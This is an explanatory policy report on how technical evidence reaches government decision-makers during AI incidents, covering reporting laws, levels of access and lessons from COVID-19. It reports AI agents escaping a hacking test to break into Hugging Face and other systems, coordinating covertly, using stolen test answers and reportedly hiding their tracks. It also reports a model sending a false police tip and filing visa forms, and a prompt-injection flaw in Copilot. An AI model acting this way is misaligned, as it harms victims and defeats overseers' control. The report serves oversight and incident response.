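# Getting technical evidence to decision-makers quickly during an AI incident

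## The technical evidence a government needs in an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or creates a serious risk of it, whether through misuse, failure or its own uninstructed actions. Examples include a chatbot helping a criminal plan an attack and a faulty program cutting off a town's electricity. If the danger is serious enough, a minister or senior official has to decide whether to warn the public, order a company to withdraw the system, or leave it running while engineers look for the fault. That decision depends on technical facts about what the system did, what triggered it, and whether other copies of it are likely to do the same.

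Governments rarely have those facts to hand. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, hold most of them. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) called AI risk management "a public problem in private hands". Companies understand the technology but lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the country as a whole. The US government is responsible for managing those risks but is still catching up on the technology. Voluntary sharing between companies and the government already faced hurdles in 2025, and Egan and colleagues expected it to become less and less adequate as companies have more to lose from openness.

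### Incidents, control incidents and near-misses

No single legal definition of an AI incident exists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether harm must already have happened. The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no one has been hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has since adopted California's definition.

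Researchers tend to define incidents more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, covers events in which AI systems "cause or nearly cause harm". The broader definition is more useful for emergency decisions because a government can do most about an event that has not yet hurt anyone, and a definition limited to harm that has already occurred keeps such events out of the official channel.

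One kind of AI incident, the control incident, is specific to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. The definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The agencies now use "super intelligence" or "SI" for what most people call AI, so their term is "SI control incident". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent that obeys malicious commands hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident under this definition.

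In a cybersecurity incident, the AI system or some other system or store of information is the target, and its confidentiality, integrity or availability is endangered, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, as when an agent exceeds its limits by breaking into another firm's network. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, similarly distinguishes AI as object from AI as subject, and includes both deliberate misuse and malfunction under AI as subject. So a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon causes an AI incident but not a control incident.

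A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The boundary between the two is unclear because a grave enough risk is itself an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems. They also point out that mature high-risk industries record near-misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

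An invented water company, which uses an AI agent to plan pump maintenance, can supply an example of each:

- **AI incident:** the agent misreads a sensor and schedules repairs on two pumps at once, leaving a district without water for a day.
- **Control incident:** the agent has permission only to read pump settings. It finds an engineer's password in a shared folder and uses it to change the settings, because that finishes the task sooner.
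- **Cybersecurity incident:** criminals break into the company's network and corrupt the maintenance records that the agent relies on.
- **Near-miss:** the agent finds the password and tries to log in, but the engineer happened to change it that morning.

In an emergency, the labels change what officials need to find out. After a break-in, they urgently need to know who the intruder is and how they got in, but after a control incident, they need to know whether the same model is likely to do the same thing that night at every other water company, where it is also running.

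### Reporting, sharing and response

People often confuse three further terms. Incident reporting is the formal notice a company sends to an authority after an event that meets a set threshold. Information sharing goes on continuously and in several directions between companies, researchers and governments, and much of it concerns weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. Incident response is the work of stopping the damage and restoring systems. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, separates the three by purpose, timing, direction and participants, and warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the means to respond. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, likewise complains that although California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, no US federal plan covers what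 happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes linking reporting to response by having developers notify a government agency, which would then take part in changing their security and safety procedures.

Responding to an incident can also remove evidence. An engineer who replaces a faulty model within the hour may well prevent further harm, but may also remove the version that investigators need to examine. Unless someone has planned for this, nobody will have the job of keeping a copy.

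### Five kinds of technical evidence

Technical evidence in an AI incident comes in five kinds: published research, evaluation results, company records, direct access to a model, and the knowledge of the staff who built or tested it.

Published research is open to anyone with the skill to read it, and an adviser can use it to learn how a class of systems tends to fail, which defences have worked, and whether a reported behaviour is plausible. But it contains little about what a particular model did in a recent incident. Public databases of AI incidents do not supply that evidence either, because they rely on news stories and voluntary submissions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that these databases lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need to work out a cause.

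Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the notices that the software around the model had neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a genuine request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. A repair for one of these faults may not fix the other. An outsider would need the logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences to identify the fault and judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, but the notices contained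 none of these.

Evaluation results come from structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers hold the most results, followed by government testing bodies and third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both the company and the government, such as METR. A positive result is strong evidence because the model has already shown the ability, for example by writing working attack code. A negative result is weaker, since a different prompt or better tools might have brought the ability out. Tests before release also can't cover everything that happens afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues list unforeseen uses, adversarial attacks and emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody designed or expected) as sources of failure that these tests miss.

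Company records are the closest thing to a flight recorder, because they let an investigator reconstruct the order of events. The most valuable are activity logs. A complete log contains the instructions an agent received, the outside information it read, its intermediate reasoning, its actions and the time of each. Other useful records describe how the company trained the model, what it changed in each version and which tools the agent could use. The developer may not hold all of these records, since some may be held by the business that deployed the agent, by a cloud provider or on the user's own machine. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people, still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

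Records may also have been deleted or never kept. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention. Logs can also mislead, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer. Even a complete set of records may leave the cause uncertain. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had access to every document and version, but still said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

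Direct access to a model lets investigators try to reproduce the behaviour. They can rerun the incident, change one condition at a time and, with the deepest form of access, examine the model's internal workings. This is the best way to learn whether the behaviour will recur and what triggers it. Investigators need the same version of the model, with the same surrounding software and settings, all of which the developer controls. The British and American government institutes had some access of this kind when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, though on a schedule agreed when there was no emergency. Access to the model cannot show how far the damage has spread, so investigators also need logs and information from the people affected.

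Staff knowledge is the least formal kind of evidence and may be the quickest to use. An engineer who worked on the model may know which of ten thousand logs to open first, or remember an odd test result that never reached a report. An hour with that person could save officials days. But recollections are less reliable than measurements, and the engineer works for a company with a stake in the answer. Ezell and colleagues observe more generally that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders. Officials therefore still need other evidence to check what staff tell them.

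### The chain of steps and the decision window

Evidence passes through seven steps between the first sign of trouble and a minister's decision. Someone notices the event (detection) and tells the government (notification). Officials or evaluators obtain the records, model or people they need (access) and find out whether the central claims are true (checking). Analysts combine the findings with existing research (synthesis), advisers explain the result and its uncertainties (advice), and the responsible person acts or declines to act (decision).

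Detection often depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. When harm is spread thinly across many users, the company may have no sign of it until users complain.

Several public bodies work along this chain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI for the British government. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until autumn 2026, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The UK Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers scientific advice in national emergencies of any kind, including the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident,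 according to the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024).

Delays add up when each step waits for the one before it. Suppose a developer detects on day 0 that its agent has been changing pump settings without permission at several water companies. This case and the durations below are invented.

| Step after detection | Days taken | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 2 | 7 |
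| Checking | 3 | 10 |
| Synthesis | 4 | 14 |
| Advice | 2 | 16 |
| Decision | 1 | 17 |

The total is 5 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 17 days. If officials halve the time that access takes, from two days to one, they save only one day. Halving the five days that notification takes would save two and a half.

Changing the order of steps can save more time than speeding up any one of them, because steps that run side by side take only as long as the longest. Analysts can start reading published work on agents and industrial controls without the company's logs, so suppose they begin on the day the notification arrives. Their four days of synthesis then run alongside access and checking, which together take five. The stage takes five days instead of nine, and the total falls to 5 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 13 days. Speeding up synthesis would then save no time, because access and checking take longer. In practice,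 the steps may not run this smoothly. Checking may raise a question that requires officials to get more access, and analysts who start early may spend two days reading about the wrong fault.

Whether four days matter depends on the decision window, the time within which a decision can still change the outcome. Suppose the developer's next update, due on day 15, will give the agent control of pumps at every company that uses it. A decision on day 16 or 17 comes too late to stop that, but a decision on day 13 is in time if someone can carry it out in two days. The time needed to carry out a decision determines how long before the harm the window closes. Egan and colleagues make a related point about AI policy as a whole: a government that waits for a threat to materialise may find that countermeasures take time to develop.

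Some incidents may leave too little time for any chain of this kind. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophic cases in which AI systems escape human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that certain events could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidental events, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cut-offs, set up in advance like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls. Engineers then have to use technical evidence beforehand, when they decide what should trigger the cut-offs.

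### The comparison with COVID-19

COVID-19 is the usual comparison because it is the recent emergency in which governments everywhere had to make very large decisions based on science that was days or weeks old. In *Formal and informal science advice in emergencies* (2021), Christopher Whitty, then England's chief medical officer, and Collet-Fenson describe the conditions as uncertainty, limited data and high speed, which would also describe an AI incident. They conclude that adapting existing structures works better than creating new ones mid-emergency. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, took over as chair of the country's AI taskforce in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (2026) presents the appointment as an attempt to borrow the Covid-19 taskforce's best practices.

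The British record offers warnings as well as practices to imitate. *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021) traces how the government began 2020 with a plan that avoided total suppression of the virus, then abruptly switched to aggressive suppression by the end of March. The psychologist Susan Michie, who took part in SAGE, argues that the country did poorly in the acute phase despite extensive, high-quality evidence and advice, and she partly blames relations between scientists and policymakers.

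Outside scientists can also study a virus more freely than an AI model. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, laboratories across the world could design tests from it without asking permission. Any country with patients could collect its own data, and research teams could correct one another's mistakes. An AI model, by contrast, is usually a company's property, so an outside scientist needs the company's consent or a legal power to examine it. A hospital that reports a new infection has little to fear from the findings, but an AI developer may be at fault, and reporting on its own model may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. The company may also hold the only copy of the model, and if it alters that copy or lets the logs expire, no other laboratory can repeat the work.

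These differences are smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can test such a model as freely as they could study the virus, though they still lack the training records and the logs of the system that went wrong. AI incidents are easier to study than outbreaks in one respect, because an investigator with proper access can run an exact copy of the system many times under controlled conditions.

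Private firms held some of the most useful pandemic data, such as records of how people moved. *Non-traditional data in pandemic preparedness and response* (2025) describes data that was inaccessible, fragmented and poorly understood by the officials who needed it. An AI developer is more like a phone company with movement records than a virology laboratory. The paper proposes that governments and private data holders agree on the terms of emergency sharing before the next crisis.

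## How and when a government learns of an incident

The developer in the pump example detected the problem on day 0 and told the government on day 5. Real developers have sometimes taken far longer to notice what their models did than to report it. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to discover this and another nine to inform the police.

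A reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days, because nobody can report an event before noticing it. It therefore helps to separate four dates: when the event happens, when the developer detects it, when a government or other victim learns of it, and when the public does.

| Incident (2026) | Event | Developer detects it | Victim or government learns | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
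| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | Alert about related activity on 27 June; link to Hugging Face known by 21 July | Hugging Face detects the breach itself by 16 July | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | – | By 24 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
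| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | May (one) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) gives no date for OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare intrusion or its first contact with the Australian government. The government must have known by 24 September, when the prime minister publicly disclosed the intrusion after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive.

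### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The developer was not named until five days later, when OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability.

Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about seven weeks before the first disclosure. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report the company released on 26 August. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded in August that some of these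 signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The technical report also shows how little an official could have done with Hugging Face's announcement alone. Someone who read it on 16 July would have known that an AI agent had attacked a company, but not which developer to call. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were still at work, breaking into OpenAI's own internal systems, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets. The agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

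The Australian public waited 98 days to hear about the intrusion into the Medicare portal, a public site with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the intrusion. If OpenAI discovered it in September and called within days, the fault lies in its monitoring, and a stricter reporting deadline would have changed little. If OpenAI knew in June, Australia needed a deadline that required it to report sooner, and didn't have one.

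The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the police department's complaint about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". Detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the company's call. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the call forward from 7 October to 29 September.

Anthropic's model submitted a false tip through a public website about unsolved murders. The police department had the tip in its records, but the site had marked it as spam, and according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic called and they searched for it. The State Department was in a similar position. It received one visa application through its public website in May and 19 more in August, and processed none of them. Anthropic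 discovered them in late September, about four months after the first. When an AI agent fills in a form, the victim has little to notice, so in cases like these a government depends almost entirely on the developer to check its own logs.

Developers have mostly looked for incidents after the fact. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three earlier cases of its models hacking outside organisations, which it disclosed on 30 July. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A week later Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. Live monitoring is hard at this scale. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that companies had come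 to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests because the volume of data was too great. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

### What the reporting laws require

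California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. The three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The table gives the deadlines for a first report in California, New York and the EU.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
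| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
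| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's law took effect in January 2026. Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour notices go to the police or another suitable public safety body. New York's duties begin in January 2027, so they did not apply to any of the incidents above. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. The day counts come from the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

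All these deadlines run from something the developer learns or decides. This is partly unavoidable, but it lets a slow or reluctant company delay its report. If a lawyer spends a week working out whether an event meets the definition, New York's 72 hours may still not have started.

The definition itself is a bigger obstacle. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, argue that the Hugging Face breach may have met none of the state tests. A critical safety incident can take four forms. Three of them require actual harm:

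- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion.

The breach injured no one and did limited financial damage, so these three drop out.

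The remaining form is the deceptive model described earlier, which Arnold and Llerena assess element by element. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving their developer. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they did. Arnold and Llerena think the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and had not set out to elicit an attack on a real company. They consider the increased risk of catastrophe the hardest element to satisfy, since stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities slightly raises the potential consequences of its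 actions.

All of these elements must hold at once, so a developer that doubts any of them can decide not to report. Some of the facts that would settle the matter take weeks to establish. By October, *The Straits Times* had carried a report that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, which would considerably strengthen the case for deception, but the state's 15 days had long passed. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the laws require a company to know in advance what a report is supposed to establish.

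The other 2026 cases fit the state definition even less well. In the Philadelphia tip, the model deceived the police by posing as a person who might know something about a killing, but the state definition covers only deception of the developer. The visa applications and the Medicare intrusion caused no injury. On this reading, if a model sent false tips to every police force in California and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it to the state.

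The European Code expressly mentions cyberattacks and allows only five days to report them, but the AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased research model was the main driver of the intrusion. However, OpenAI did not keep the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, for internal use, so a regulator could argue either way. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August, after the breach.

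Even a legally required report can leave out important details. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know about the Hugging Face incident, including how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed, whether any harm was continuing, and when OpenAI planned to restart the tests. They propose basing reporting requirements on how much an event teaches the government about risk. Unexpected behaviour, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure would be enough to require a report, even without proof of deception or any injuries.

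If thousands of agents got past their limits over one summer, a lower bar would send thousands of immediate reports to an office that may have a dozen staff, and the one that matters could go unread. Most of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October had, by its own account, "minimal real-world impact". Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters, which companies could anonymise and combine. Periodic reports seem right for the visa forms, but would have been wrong for the alert of 27 June, which looked minor to the people on call that day. The 27 June case shows that the sorting cannot depend wholly on the developer's first impression of severity.

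### The White House demand and the October guidance

Anthropic's disclosures in October prompted the White House to ask for much more than the states do. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up to lead federal policy on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The statement also did not define "immediately" in hours, and it set no threshold for reporting, so read literally it would cover every one of the summer's escapes.

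The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a reporting system. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The adoption of the charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. In early November, Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, still described reporting arrangements that were being built. For now the "mandate" is a public demand backed by an accord that Trump has called "morally binding".

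The most detailed federal text is the voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which came out the day after the meeting. It sets out ten practices in five stages. The last stage, "Report", consists of coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for companies to report near-misses as well as incidents to the three agencies. It also recommends that companies rehearse their reporting in drills and open a channel for outsiders to report problems to them. Such a channel would have been useful to Hugging Face, which spent days as the victim of an agent whose owner it could not identify.

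Some practices in the guidance may apply only above a certain severity, but the guidance does not set that threshold, and the agencies list severity scores under future work. Under the guidance, a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company, but NSA (2026), announcing the same document four days later, described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that worked from the announcement could therefore leave out an incident like the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

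American experience with cyberattacks suggests that even a binding reporting rule may take years to arrive. In 2022 Congress passed CIRCIA, a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only once CISA issues a final rule. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) expected publication as early as September, but Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Once in force, it will bind infrastructure operators such as a water company, but not the developer of an AI agent that changed the company's pump settings.

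### The 24-hour rule for disease outbreaks

Public health has had a rule of this kind for much longer. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it may amount to an international emergency. In 2025, researchers proposed a 24-hour notification rule for AI incidents.

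The Regulations have a better-designed reporting threshold than the state AI laws. Countries must always report a few diseases. For other events, officials answer four questions: whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The country must report the event if the answer to any two is yes. An official can answer most of these questions on the first day without knowing what the pathogen is. A similar list for AI might include whether the behaviour was unexpected, whether it reached systems outside the company, whether it could be happening elsewhere, and whether the developer has failed to stop it. The Hugging Face breach would have met at least three of these criteria by the time OpenAI connected it to its own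 agents, and nobody would have needed to argue about what deception means.

In January 2020 the rule worked badly. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on the website of the city's health commission, not from a formal notification. Its office in China found the notice, about a cluster of pneumonia cases, on 31 December 2019. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January. The Regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours, but the authorities replied on 3 January, with a count of 44 cases. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the genome did not become public until 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, though an independent panel concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria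 by 22 January.

So WHO received a notice within days but lacked the facts it most needed for almost three weeks. A 24-hour rule for AI could fail in the same way if a developer promptly reported "unexpected agent activity" but didn't say whether it could happen again. Developers have a similar incentive to say little, because reporting a dangerous model risks losing customers, just as reporting an outbreak risks travel bans. WHO had no power to punish China for incomplete answers, whereas a national government can fine a company on its own territory.

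The part of the Regulations that did work allows WHO to act on information from unofficial sources and ask the country concerned to confirm it, which is how WHO came to ask questions on 1 January. Many unofficial sources, including Hugging Face, Transluce and *The Wall Street Journal*, have already provided information about AI incidents. An agency with the right to put such information to a developer and get a first answer within a day would not have to wait for the developer's own review. On 16 July it could have asked each of a handful of companies whether the agent was theirs. Some might not have known, but OpenAI would have had to look while the agents were still running. Whether officials could then inspect the records themselves is a separate question of access.

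This would help Australia less. The Health Regulations work between countries, and no comparable treaty covers AI incidents. Australia can pass a law that binds OpenAI's business there, but if the company first reports an intrusion to the US federal government or to California, nothing obliges either government to tell Australia.

### Lawsuits and distraction

A company's lawyers have good reasons to dislike prompt, candid reporting. Hoefer observes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. In the week that OpenAI released its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the breach, and other state attorneys general had already asked it to preserve documents. Engineers object that drafting reports for a regulator in the first hours takes time away from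 stopping the damage. Early accounts are also often wrong, and a company may later have to defend a mistake it made in good faith.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first, followed by a thorough account after the company has resolved the incident or when officials ask for it. The Code of Practice also splits reporting into stages. A developer that has signed it files an initial report, then updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

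How much this helps depends on what goes into the first notice. The developer in the pump example might write:

> Our maintenance agent has been changing pump settings without permission at four water companies. We have switched it off at three and cannot reach the fourth. We do not know the cause. You can reach us at this number at any hour.

Someone outside the response team could write such a notice in ten minutes, without admitting negligence or making claims about causes that could turn out to be false. The notice would let an official call the fourth water company, which is the most valuable thing anyone can do that day. The objection that reporting distracts responders is weak against a notice this short, though much stronger against demands for a full analysis within 72 hours.

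Arnold and Llerena go further and suggest that many incidents, including ones like Hugging Face, could tolerate more relaxed timelines. They were writing in July, before OpenAI's technical report. That report makes Hugging Face look like a poor example, because the agents were still breaking into systems three days after the first disclosure and there were victims besides Hugging Face. A full account could have waited until August, but notice of the incident was needed sooner.

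Confidentiality only partly addresses the legal worry. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors. CIRCIA goes further and bars litigants from using a report as evidence in court. Neither law protects the underlying logs and emails, which a court can still order a company to hand over, and the Alabama subpoena shows that a prosecutor doesn't need an official incident report to start an inquiry. A company that reports promptly therefore still faces legal risk for what it did, but a short confidential notice adds little to that risk. This makes the lawyers' objection much weaker against the notice than against the full account. Protection like CIRCIA's seems worth having for the full account, since engineers will write less if they expect their words to be used in court. Hoefer cites work by GovAI, an AI governance think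 tank, that also recommends finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, including reports of near-misses.

A confidential report to a government doesn't help the victim unless someone also tells the victim. The White House was right to demand openness with "the entities involved", whatever legal force its demand had. Hugging Face needed to know whose agent had its credentials, and Modal's customer needed to know that there was an agent at all. Victims can be warned privately, without the company publishing anything.

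Confidentiality rules can also keep a report from the officials who need to act on it. A notice that reaches the California Office of Emergency Services on the first day does not automatically reach the people in Washington, London or Canberra who may have to decide whether to switch a system off. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies tell the state about their internal use of models, because the federal government will often have to act on a national security risk. They note that the EU AI Act already allows confidentiality agreements under which European authorities could share such information with other countries.

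## Access to models, records and staff inside AI companies

An official who has received a notice knows that something went wrong and whom to call. To find out why it happened and whether it could happen again, the official needs access to the developer's models, records or staff. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts listed many questions that OpenAI's first public statements had not answered. They could have answered some with only a copy of the model, but for others they would have needed the logs or a short conversation with the engineer who was on call on 27 June.

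### Levels of access

| Level of access | What investigators can do | A question from the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Send prompts to the released model, as a customer would | Does the version on sale try to get around its limits in the same way? |
| Version with safeguards removed | Test the model without its filters or its trained refusals | Would the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off have stopped the attack? |
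| Internal workings or weights | Measure activity inside the model, or retrain it | Were the agents trying to deceive anyone? |
| Logs and training records | Reconstruct events and earlier behaviour | What instructions and incentives did the agents have, and had anything similar happened before? |
| Interviews with staff | Ask about decisions and about gaps in the records | Why did the tests continue after the alert? |

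Anyone can open a customer account in minutes, but it gives a poor view of a model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on the public version can hide them, and that usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials for a reliable result. In the July attack, a customer account would have been nearly useless because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

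Removing the safeguards solves part of this problem. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and can turn off the separate filters that block them. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher whose questions Arnold and Llerena collected, asked whether the agents in the breach were helpful-only. If so, the incident would be weaker evidence about the models people use. Neither model was helpful-only, but OpenAI had turned off the filters against hacking for the test. An investigator with both versions could repeat the test with the filters on.

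Testers can have different degrees of access to a model's internal workings. Grey-box access lets them see some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. This can make results less variable, so testers need fewer runs. White-box access also lets them see the model's full internal activity and retrain the model. It might help them determine whether the model was deceptive, which can affect whether there is a legal duty to report, but researchers cannot yet infer a model's intentions from its internal activity with much confidence.

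Logs and training records are better for answering Casper's question of whether strong pressure in the task produced the behaviour or it emerged more naturally. Staff can explain things that were never logged, such as how they tried to contain the agents and which measures failed.

Investigators also need time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. They propose three levels of access, because the EU Code of Practice asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". A minor update would need only black-box access (prompts and answers) with minimal background information. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access. White-box access, with comprehensive information, would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result. An emergency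 decision resembles this last case, but white-box access also requires the most security precautions, which are better negotiated before an incident than on its first day.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what outsiders obtained after an AI incident. On 29 July, 13 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation. Six covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and cooperation between agents. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct.

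Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence, and they spent six days there in total.

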